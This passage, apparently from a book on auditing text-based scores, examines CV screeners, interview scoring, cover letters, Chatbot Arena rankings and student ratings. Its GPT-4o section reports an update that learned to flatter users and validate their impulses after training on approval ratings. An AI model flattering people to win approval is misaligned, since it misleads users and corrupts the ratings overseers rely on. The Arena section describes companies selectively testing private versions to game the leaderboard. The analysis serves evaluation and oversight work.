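Lan and colleagues ran a randomised test on a large live platform. The new ranking raised the number of reviews people viewed by 0.79 percent and the share of review readers who then bought by 0.27 percent. These gains are small, but few text scores have passed any test against an outcome that matters to the institution. The result supports using the score to order reviews on a platform that wants more sales, but it doesn't show whether customers were happier with what they bought.

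### CVs that match the advertisement

Recruitment software can score a CV by comparing it with the job description, without using marks or votes. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests of two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Two of the campaign group's employees applied for jobs it had previously advertised, one as a legal officer and one as a technologist. For each job, the testers posted ten identical advertisements and sent the same CV to all ten.

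Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. If an employer had rejected everyone below 6, two of the ten identical legal officer applications would have failed. When the testers set that cut-off and reapplied, the software enforced it inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

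The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal curve are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so a range of 1.73 points implies that the noise in the legal officer's score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.56 points. If two applicants deserved scores half a point apart, noise of that size would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. An employer could cheaply cut the noise to a third by scoring each CV nine times and taking the average.

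Averaging wouldn't change which kinds of CV score well. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the employees also gave ChatGPT their previous jobs and the full advertisement, asked it to write a CV, and left the results unedited. The technologist's version had a placeholder instead of a degree, yet it scored 4.57 in all but one of its applications and 4.4 in the other, well above the best score for the human-written CV. ChatGPT's CVs also did better for the legal job and on Manatal.

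Talenteria (2026) replied that its software doesn't intentionally favour CVs written by AI. It said a CV that follows the wording of an advertisement may look like a better match because it contains more of the same terms. The company's intentions don't matter to an audit, and its explanation supports the criticism. Every applicant can read the advertisement, so repeating its words is poor evidence that someone can do the job.

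The comparison was not a clean edit test, because the human-written CVs were bare lists of education and employment, while ChatGPT had the job advertisement to work from. A CV tailored by hand might have scored just as well, so the tests can't separate the effect of machine writing from the effect of tailoring. They also involved only one applicant for each job, and no human recruiters were asked to assess the same CVs. Talenteria points out that recruiters can disagree about a CV too.

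A CV written in English is some evidence of proficiency in English, which weakens one of the group's complaints. Manatal's score for the legal officer rose from 60 to 70 percent when the testers added a requirement for "Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French, or Spanish-language proficiency", although the CV mentioned no language qualifications.

Talenteria has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family, and says it now extracts more specific criteria from each job description. It releases a new version about once a month. The results from early 2026 may therefore no longer describe the product, and an employer who validated this month's version would soon be using a different one.

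### Interviews that a machine will judge

Talenteria also says that its software supports recruiters and shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision. Research on recorded interviews suggests that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds.

*From Opacity to Transparency* presents eight studies by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues. Job-seekers who expected software to assess their interviews felt more stress and exaggerated more than those who expected a person. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, adds that participants reported the exaggeration themselves and an analysis of their videos confirmed it. The software gave people who exaggerated the same scores as people who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down.

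This seems to be a good reason to have a person check the scores, but a recruiter who reads the score before watching the interview is a poor check on it. Evaluators who could see the software's scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgment. Employers could ask recruiters to record their own rating first, as the scholarship fund does when it hides the text score from its panel.

Explaining the process helped the applicants. When the researchers told one group that the software would look at facial expressions, keywords and the sentiment of what they said, and would rate qualities such as teamwork, the group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator, Melancon reports. In the Kenyan experiment on phone use, by contrast, disclosing the rule led to more gaming. The Kenyan participants saw an exact formula and had a week to respond, while the interviewees got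 only a general description. Applicants who had months to practise for the same criteria might exaggerate again, and the software would still be unable to detect it.

### Leadership exercises

The best evidence for scoring text comes from exercises that resemble the job, such as the simulated work that would-be managers do at assessment centres. Psychologists usually rate this work. In *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, Bronkhorst and Becker (2026) tested whether software could rate it instead.

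*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes how developers built software to identify skills in job applicants' writing. They collected the written responses of 15,411 people who had applied for leadership jobs at 283 companies between 2012 and 2021. Each applicant had written about 2,200 words on some 20 business situations. An algorithm found 38 groups of words and ideas that tended to occur together, and psychologists interpreted each group as a skill, such as strategic thinking. Experts then labelled examples of the skills, and the software learned to find them in new responses.

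In a fresh sample of 1,168 applicants, the software's scores correlated at 0.63 with those of three assessors, each with more than 30 years' experience. Across three samples, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.63 and 0.73. The scores also correlated at 0.51 to 0.54 with outside measures of success, based on how people's careers had progressed. That is much stronger than the scholarship fund's correlation of 0.30 with its panel. It is also stronger than the 0.29 that Sackett and colleagues estimated for assessment centres in general, although they looked at job performance.

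Such a high figure calls for some caution. One of the samples had only 80 leaders at a manufacturing company, and with 80 people a correlation of 0.51 has a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.66. If employers used similar exercises to decide whom to promote, part of the correlation would be circular. Bronkhorst also works for an assessment company, Evalex Talent Solutions, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

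The researchers consider it an advantage that the software's scores were more spread out than the assessors'. But a wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between candidates, because adding random numbers to the scores would also widen it. The correlations with outside measures are better evidence.

The training responses are also from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. A candidate who takes the exercise at home today could ask a chatbot how to handle all 20 situations. An employer who wants to rely on these correlations should therefore supervise the exercise, or test the scores again on recent candidates.

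### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The market for freelance programmers shows how much a chatbot can damage a score based on written text. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. A carefully tailored cover letter can work this way, because anyone could write one but only the stronger candidates find it worth the effort.

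In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal addressed the advertised job. Before chatbots became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal to employers because it reflected the effort a worker had put into the application, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

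After chatbots became common, employers on a hiring platform became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the workers they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more effort were slightly less tailored on average.

Completion is a selective label because it is observed only for workers who get the job. This is unlikely to explain the change in the link between tailoring and completion. Employers relied more on tailoring in the earlier period, so range restriction, the narrower spread of tailoring among hired workers, should have hidden more of the link then than later.

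To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data. In the model, tailoring correlated at 0.55 with ability. They then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing. In that simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, partly because workers had to compete on price and able workers tend to have higher costs.

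*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain subscriptions could use the tool, so the researchers could compare those with and without access. Using it made a letter 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent.

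The tool wrote only 17 percent of the letters, but a small share can do a lot of damage. Suppose tailoring correlates at 0.55 with ability, and a random share p of applicants then switch to machine-written letters. These letters vary as much as the others and average d standard deviations more tailored, but they reveal nothing about ability. The correlation across all applicants becomes

0.55 × (1 − p) / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²).

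With p = 0.17 and d = 1.31, this is 0.41, so the correlation has fallen by a quarter. The fall in callbacks was larger, perhaps because many other applicants were using GPT-4, which had come out a month before the platform's tool. Employers couldn't see who had used either one, and tailoring became less useful even to workers who hadn't used the platform's tool.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. This seems to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the simulation removed the signal completely, whereas real employers could still learn something from the letters. Employers also paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the platform, and the correlation between reputation and callbacks rose by 22 percent. The totals could also have stayed the same while the mix of people hired changed, and the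 data cover only the first five months after the launch. The shift to reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no past work to show.

Human readers may be less swayed by machine-written letters than a text score would be. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weak applicants' letters the most but didn't get them more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages, which have little influence on recruiters. A score based on the whole letter could give applicants credit for those passages.

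### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Institutions also use text to judge the merit of things they pay for. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides healthcare to millions of former soldiers, used a tool to help decide which contracts to cancel, the news organisation ProPublica reported in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote the tool while working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

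The tool gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the department could do without it. The model was instructed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. In total, it marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

ProPublica found basic errors in the results. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. By the time of ProPublica's report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine that researchers used to develop cancer treatments.

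The target here was whether veterans and the department would be worse off without the contract. The opening pages of a contract are a poor guide to this because they may describe a maintenance service without mentioning which hospital or laboratory depends on it, or whether the department's own staff could do the work. A better language model would have read the values correctly, but it still couldn't have found information missing from those pages.

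Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and follow its output, and the department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. Such a review can catch mistakes, but the reviewers knew which contracts the tool had marked. The interview studies suggest that this knowledge could have influenced them.

A blind check would have taken little work. Staff who used the services could have judged 100 marked contracts mixed with 100 unmarked ones, without knowing which were which. If they had found that the department needed 10 of the marked ones, the whole list of 2,000 would probably have contained between 100 and 350 such mistakes. Their judgments of the unmarked contracts would have shown how much waste the tool had missed.

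### Which text scores have stronger links

| Text | Target | Reference measure | Use the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays for a French certificate | Command of French | Trained raters' marks | Marking alongside a human rater |
| School and university essays | Quality of writing and argument | Graders' marks, which may reward length | A second opinion, once the institution has tested it on its own essays |
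| Online reviews | More sales for the platform | A randomised test | Choosing which reviews to show first |
| CVs | Ability to do the job | None | Finding stated facts, such as a licence |
| Recorded interviews | Ability to do the job | Human evaluators, who noticed exaggeration | Transcripts for recruiters to read |
| Leadership exercises | Skill as a manager | Expert ratings and career progress | One part of a selection, if candidates write unaided |
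| Cover letters since ChatGPT | Ability to do the job | Completed jobs | Very little |
| Government contracts | Value to veterans | None before use | Suggesting which contracts staff should read first |

The French essays and the leadership exercises have the strongest links to merit, and in both the text is a sample of the skill the institution wants. A candidate can't write good French without knowing French. A CV or a cover letter only describes the writer's abilities, and someone who lacks those abilities can write the same description. Contracts are even less closely linked to what they stand in for, because the people who draft them aren't trying to explain why the work matters.

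It also helps if everyone writes about the same thing under the same conditions. All the leadership candidates dealt with similar business problems, so differences between their responses depended more on how they thought. When applicants choose their own subject, the score also reflects what they have had the chance to do and who helped them describe it.

How easily people can produce a text without the skill matters as much as what the text is about. Tailoring a cover letter was good evidence of ability while it took effort, but it stopped being evidence once it became effortless, even if the software and the definition of tailoring stayed the same. Any correlation researchers measured on unsupervised writing before 2023 therefore needs retesting.

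More accurate software can't make up for a weak link between a text and the quality it stands in for. Software that assessed cover letters perfectly would still be poor at predicting who will finish the job, while Page's crude word counts might rank beginners in a supervised French exam reasonably well.

The scholarship fund's statements are closer to cover letters than to leadership exercises. Applicants write them at home about their own achievements, and most want support for something other than writing. The fund could replace the statement with a supervised hour on a common problem in each field. For example, it could show all the film-makers the same badly edited scene and ask how they would fix it. A score for those answers would be more likely to track the quality of their films, though the panel would still have to check that it did.

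## Sentiment as a stand-in for merit

Sentiment analysis uses software to estimate from a text how the writer feels about something. The scholarship fund's text score works partly this way, because it gives high marks to positive prose.

A ranking by sentiment reflects merit only if the software correctly infers writers' feelings from their words and people feel more positive about better things. Suppose a fund asks each applicant's teacher for a reference letter and scores its warmth. If the scores correlate at 0.8 with teachers' opinions, and those opinions correlate at 0.4 with the quality of applicants' work, the scores will correlate with quality at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, provided they carry no other information about quality. Software that measured teachers' opinions perfectly would raise this only to 0.4.

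The two links need different tests. To test the first, the fund could ask teachers for their opinions in confidence and compare these with their letters' scores. To test the second, it needs the panel's ratings of the work.

### From words to feeling

The simplest software counts the positive and negative words in a text. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald tried a general-purpose word list from psychology on American companies' annual reports. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not usually negative in finance. Others, such as "cancer" and "mine", mainly showed which industry a company was in, so ranking companies by tone would have made drug makers and mining companies look negative whatever their prospects. Loughran and McDonald compiled a new list for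 finance, and companies later learned to avoid its negative words when writing for investors' software.

Language models do better because they use context. A word counter would count the film-maker's phrase "not too bad" as negative because it contains "bad". *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje et al., 2024) compared GPT models with human readers on almost 48,000 tweets and headlines in 12 languages. The models' ratings of sentiment and similar qualities correlated with the readers' at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English word lists.

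These figures measure agreement with human readers, who can misjudge a writer too. A teacher may write a warm letter about a weak student out of kindness, and both a language model and a reader would probably believe it. The fund would also have to compare groups of teachers, since some may write more reserved letters than others about equally good students.

### Votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, largely avoids having to infer what people prefer by asking them directly. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes before seeing their names. The votes show which answers people like, but not whether they like them for being correct or for being pleasant to read.

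Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(βA − βB)).

A regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the style of the answers:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)).

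Each z measures how much more of some feature A's answer has than B's, and the matching γ measures how much that feature affects the vote. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-word gap gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 words long but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. The other features are the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

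Length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for style dropped the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing ranking whose users also strongly preferred certain lengths and formats.

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. In the votes that Arena analysed, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. These rates correspond to leads of 100 and 220 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which Arena's scores resemble.

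Those are raw rates, so they could arise because the strongest models were also the most cheerful. The regression accounts for this by comparing answers from the same model in different tones. If two models are equally strong and a very positive tone adds 0.575 to the exponent, the cheerful answer will win 64 percent of the time, and the regression will attribute those wins to tone instead of the model. But if no model ever varied its tone, the votes could not be used to separate the effect of tone from the strength of the model.

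When the regression controlled for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. Chen and colleagues also removed the formatting terms and found that a positive tone still had a strong effect. The full regression is better evidence, because without those terms the estimated effect of tone can include the effect of any formatting that tends to accompany it.

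### Why controlling for tone can go too far

Nobody assigned tones to answers at random, so the analysis is observational, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A cheerful answer may win because it is also a better one. Suppose voters ignore tone completely and choose a correct answer over a wrong one 85 percent of the time, or pick at random if both are correct or both are wrong. Suppose also that models tend to sound cheerful when they have solved the problem, so that 70 percent of very positive answers are correct and only 30 percent of neutral ones. The very positive answer then wins

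0.49 × 0.85 + 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.15 = 0.64

of the time, which is exactly the rate that Arena found. In this case, the regression would treat some of the advantage of being correct as an effect of tone, and a model that solved more problems would lose part of the lead it deserved. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give a similar example for length, since a model that explains its reasoning step by step produces answers that are both longer and more likely to be right.

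Tone can also be part of what makes an answer good. Someone who has just failed an exam may need encouragement as well as a study plan. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A single γ for all requests can't account for the same tone helping one answer and hurting another. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in its ranking of models that search the web, and left style control off by default for that ranking.

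The correction can also be too small. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of Gemini's tone labels with human judgments, so the labels' accuracy as a measure of feeling is untested here. Random errors in the labels would make the regression underestimate the effect of tone, so models that write cheerfully would keep some of their undeserved advantage.

Arena could settle much of this with an edit test, by showing voters the same answer in two tones, with the same facts and formatting, and counting how often the warmer version wins. That would measure how tone affects votes, but someone would still have to decide for which requests a warm tone makes an answer better. In the meantime, it makes sense to look at rankings both with and without style control, which Arena publishes for four of its leaderboards.

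### The best of 27 versions

AI companies have strong reasons to do well in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of the site's contests and found that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking.

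Choosing the best of many scores also selects for luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to keep will tend to benefit from the noise. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, about the level in this experiment, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score 20 points too high.

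The two sides disagree about how large this effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. That is plausible for a well-tested model, because more votes mean a smaller standard error.

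New votes remove luck from the scores, but not real differences in how much voters like each version. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena considers it good if testing helps companies find their best version, which is true to the extent that votes track merit. If 27 versions differ mainly in how agreeable they sound, the company will release the most agreeable one, and its score will stay high however many new votes are collected.

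In April 2025 Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick in its ranking was an experimental version customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same version fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone.

Companies can also train on the site's conversations. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, drawing 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. The researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena.

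Arena pointed out that a language model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. Singh and colleagues used the test because its rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with the site's. But, as with the fund's writing workshop, a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that raising one score will raise the other. MMLU is also a narrow comparison because it wouldn't detect a real improvement in conversation.

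### What Arena does now

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every company test several versions in private and gives the results only to that company. If the company then releases one of the versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the role of luck in the score, but it doesn't meet the request by Singh and colleagues that Arena publish every score, including those of versions a company drops. Willison argues that the hidden scores would help people judge how well companies are building useful models.

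Arena has also begun to correct for other influences on votes. Since March 2026 it has turned some ordinary chats into contests partway through. It found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. In May it added a term for each effect to the regression.

The most important change for an audit came in July 2026, when Arena started to compare votes with factual accuracy. Its software extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities to fit a set of claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability counts as more accurate. Arena has checked more than two million claims this way, and about 87 percent of those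 in ordinary chats were true.

Votes and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the models voters liked best fell in the rankings when accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's and xAI's models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or stay level. Claude models had gained from the earlier controls for style and tone, so controlling for style is evidently not the same as rewarding accuracy. However, this comparison involves different models more than a year apart.

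Accuracy is also a proxy for merit. The software averages accuracy over claims, so an answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one false one, even if the second is far more useful. Arena therefore gives accuracy a weight of only 25 percent in the combined ranking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that users have to switch this ranking on. The default ranking still uses votes.

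### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' approval. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly on several reward signals. For this update to the GPT-4o model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

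In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says the thumbs data and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. The thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because OpenAI gives no results from training the model without it.

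OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The automatic tests gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, and a model that learns to please people will do well on any test that measures their approval.

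Some of OpenAI's expert testers had independent evidence, because they judged the model against the company's written principles for its behaviour. They reported that it "felt" slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, which reached all users on April 25. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

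OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery to its release process, treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release even if A/B tests look good, and give more weight to the judgment of testers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight than their immediate reactions. That promise should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less for someone who remains happy for months with a chatbot that encourages a false belief, so the direct tests for flattery are the more valuable change.

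Thumbs data still has some use despite the episode. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so thumbs-down ratings may be a good way to find bad answers even if thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to choose among acceptable ones.

### Students' ratings of their teachers

Universities have relied on a similar proxy for decades. Students rate the teacher at the end of a course, and many universities consider the average rating when they decide whom to promote. If the target is how much students learn, researchers can test the proxy in courses where several teachers each take one section and all the students sit the same exam. They check whether the sections with the highest-rated teachers have the best exam results.

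In 1981 the psychologist Peter Cohen combined results from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' overall ratings and exam results. This figure supported the use of ratings for many years. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reanalysed the evidence and found that the strong correlations came from small studies, while large studies showed little or no relation. It concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated.

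Small studies can mislead if journals prefer positive results. With ten sections, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the small studies that got published would report strong correlations even if the true correlation were close to zero.

Another weakness of most of these studies is that students often choose their sections. Carrell and West (2010) avoided this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. Students of highly rated teachers tended to do well in the exam for that course but worse in later courses that built on it. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) also found a negative relation between ratings and later performance at Bocconi University in Italy. Ratings there varied with the weather too.

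At the Air Force Academy, whether the link is positive or negative depends on the target. A university that cares about this term's exam could defend using the ratings, but one that wants students to be ready for harder courses could promote the wrong people by relying on them.

One reason may be that learning can feel unpleasant. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned Harvard physics students to either a polished lecture or a class where they worked on problems in groups, covering the same material. The students who worked on problems learned more but believed they had learned less. If students rate a class by how much they think they have learned, teachers who switch to the better method may get lower ratings.

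Ratings can also reflect who students think the teacher is. In *What's in a Name* (MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt, 2015), two instructors of an online course each taught one group under a man's name and another under a woman's. Students gave higher ratings to the instructor they believed was a man. The study is close to a clean edit test, but it involved only 43 students.

Defenders of ratings point to their consistency. If any two students' ratings of the same teacher correlate at only 0.2, the formula the fund used for its panel gives the average of 25 students' ratings a reliability of 0.86, higher than the panel's own reliability. But that agreement may reflect how much the students enjoyed the course, and they don't yet know what they will remember next year.

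Student ratings are easier to defend as reports of what a teacher did than as a measure of learning. Linse (2017), in *Interpreting and using student ratings data*, argues that ratings record students' perceptions, not their learning, and that committees should use them alongside other evidence. Students are the only people who attend the whole course, so they are well placed to report whether the teacher turned up, explained the assignments and returned work on time. A university could check some of their answers, such as whether essays came back within three weeks, against its own records. The studies of learning don't count against this use, because a teacher can be punctual and still teach badly.

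### Ranking papers by the praise in their citations

Researchers usually judge a scientific paper's influence by how many later papers cite it, although some of those citations may be critical. In *Determining sentiment in citation text and analyzing its impact*, Ghosh, Das and Chakraborty (2017) proposed counting praise and criticism separately. Their software labels each sentence that cites a paper as positive, neutral or negative and gives it 1, 0.5 or −0.5 points respectively. It multiplies these points by 2, 1 or −1, depending on how reliable the citing paper seems from its own citations, then adds them up to get the cited paper's "M-index".

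The software labelled 87.5 percent of 2,000 test sentences correctly, but 1,739 of the sentences were neutral, so a program that labelled every sentence neutral would have been right 87 percent of the time. The software correctly labelled only 33 of the 194 positive sentences and 13 of the 67 negative ones. It therefore missed most of the information the index was meant to add.

Its word lists have the same fault that Loughran and McDonald found in finance. They count "however", "while" and "although" as negative, though scientists use these words in all kinds of sentences. The positive list includes "popular" and "widely used", which describe how many people use a method, not how good it is. Ghosh and colleagues point out that criticism is also hard to detect because scientists tend to phrase it politely.

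Switching from a plain citation count to the M-index changed the rank of only three of the 40 papers cited in the test sentences. The researchers attribute this to the small number of positive and negative sentences in their data. The formula also contributes, because neutral citations earn points. A paper with 110 neutral citations from ordinary papers scores 55, which is more than the 52 scored by a paper with 80 neutral and 12 positive citations.

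The multiplier can make criticism raise a score. A negative citation from a paper that the index rates as unreliable adds −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 points, the same as a neutral mention in an ordinary paper, while praise from the same unreliable paper subtracts a point.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the index only with the citation count, so they had no evidence that it ranks better papers higher. Auditors would first have to choose a target, because "worth", the word Ghosh and colleagues use, could mean that a paper's results are correct, original or useful to other scientists. If the auditors chose correctness, specialists could judge it by checking the methods and, where possible, rerunning the analysis.

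To test whether a citation's wording reflects the researcher's opinion, the auditors could ask researchers, in confidence, what they think of the work they cited. Where that isn't possible, two readers could label each sentence independently. The auditors should report what share of the positive sentences and what share of the negative sentences the software finds, because overall accuracy is almost meaningless when most sentences are neutral. They would also need a large sample, because only about 3 percent of the sentences were negative. Finding a hundred negative sentences would take a random sample of about 3,000.

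To test the link between feeling and merit, the specialists could assess 300 papers without knowing how often or how warmly others had cited them. The sample should include papers with few citations, because leaving them out would narrow the range and hide part of the link. Papers should be compared with others from the same field and year, since older papers have had longer to collect citations.

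The auditors should then compare how well the M-index and the plain count correlate with the specialists' ratings. If the two measures correlate at 0.95 with each other and at about 0.3 with the ratings, 300 papers would be enough to estimate the difference between their correlations with the ratings to within about 0.03. If the index does no better than the count, there is no reason to analyze the sentences. The auditors should repeat this comparison with human labels in place of the software's. If the index still adds nothing, the problem is that praise is a poor indicator of correctness.

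They should also check discriminant validity by measuring how famous each paper's authors were before it came out. If the index correlates more strongly with fame than with the specialists' ratings, it may mostly measure the respect scientists show to well-known colleagues.

Finally, the auditors should test how easily authors could game the index. Three neutral citations make a paper "very reliable", which doubles the value of every citation it gives. If four friends each wrote a paper praising the other three's papers, each paper would receive three positive citations worth 2 points apiece. Its score of 6 would equal that of a paper with 12 neutral citations from ordinary papers, even if no one outside the group had read it.

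## How much confidence the link deserves and what uses it permits

After correction for noise, the fund's text score correlates at 0.375 with the quality of applicants' work. But it correlates more strongly with fluency, and an applicant can gain 6 points by sounding more confident. The trustees have to decide what they may use the score for.

### When two good links make a bad chain

Institutions often have no direct evidence of how a score relates to its target. They may have only one study that relates the score to the label and another that relates the label to the target.

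Suppose a score correlates at 0.7 with readers' marks, and the marks correlate at 0.6 with quality. The correlation between score and quality could still be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. To see why, let S be the score, M the marks and Q the quality, each in standard deviations from its average. If S and M correlate at a, and Q and M correlate at b, then

S = aM + √(1 − a²) u

Q = bM + √(1 − b²) v.

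Here u is the part of the score that the marks don't predict, and v is the part of quality that they don't predict. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with M. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over all applicants gives

correlation of S and Q = ab + c√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where c is the correlation between u and v. Neither study contains any information about c, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the result is 0.42 ± 0.57.

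Anyone who multiplies the two correlations to get 0.42 is assuming that c is zero. c would be negative if the software rewarded a kind of polish that readers ignore, and applicants with that polish tended to do worse work than their marks suggest. An auditor who can argue that c lies between −0.3 and 0.3 can narrow the range to between 0.25 and 0.59, and critics can then dispute the limits on c.

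The lowest possible correlation is above zero only if ab is greater than √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Squaring both sides gives a²b² > 1 − a² − b² + a²b², which simplifies to

a² + b² > 1.

For correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, the squares add up to 0.85. This is less than 1, so the two studies' results don't guarantee a positive correlation between the first and last variables. For 0.8 and 0.7, the squares add up to 1.13, and the correlation must be at least 0.13. Longer chains need stronger links. To guarantee a positive correlation, two equal links must each exceed 0.71, three must each exceed 0.87, and four must each exceed 0.92.

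The fund also relies on a chain, because its target is the quality of finished work, but 0.375 is the text score's correlation with performance on a supervised task. If performance on the task correlates at 0.8 with the quality of finished work, the text score's correlation with that quality could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.86. The fund can avoid this problem by correlating the text score directly with the panel's portfolio ratings. Even 100 portfolios would give an estimate to within about 0.2.

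### Updating on test results

An auditor can combine several tests by expressing confidence as odds. The trustees first have to say what would make the link useful, for example a correlation of at least 0.3 with the panel's ratings. After each test,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a useful link gives this result ÷ chance that a useless link does).

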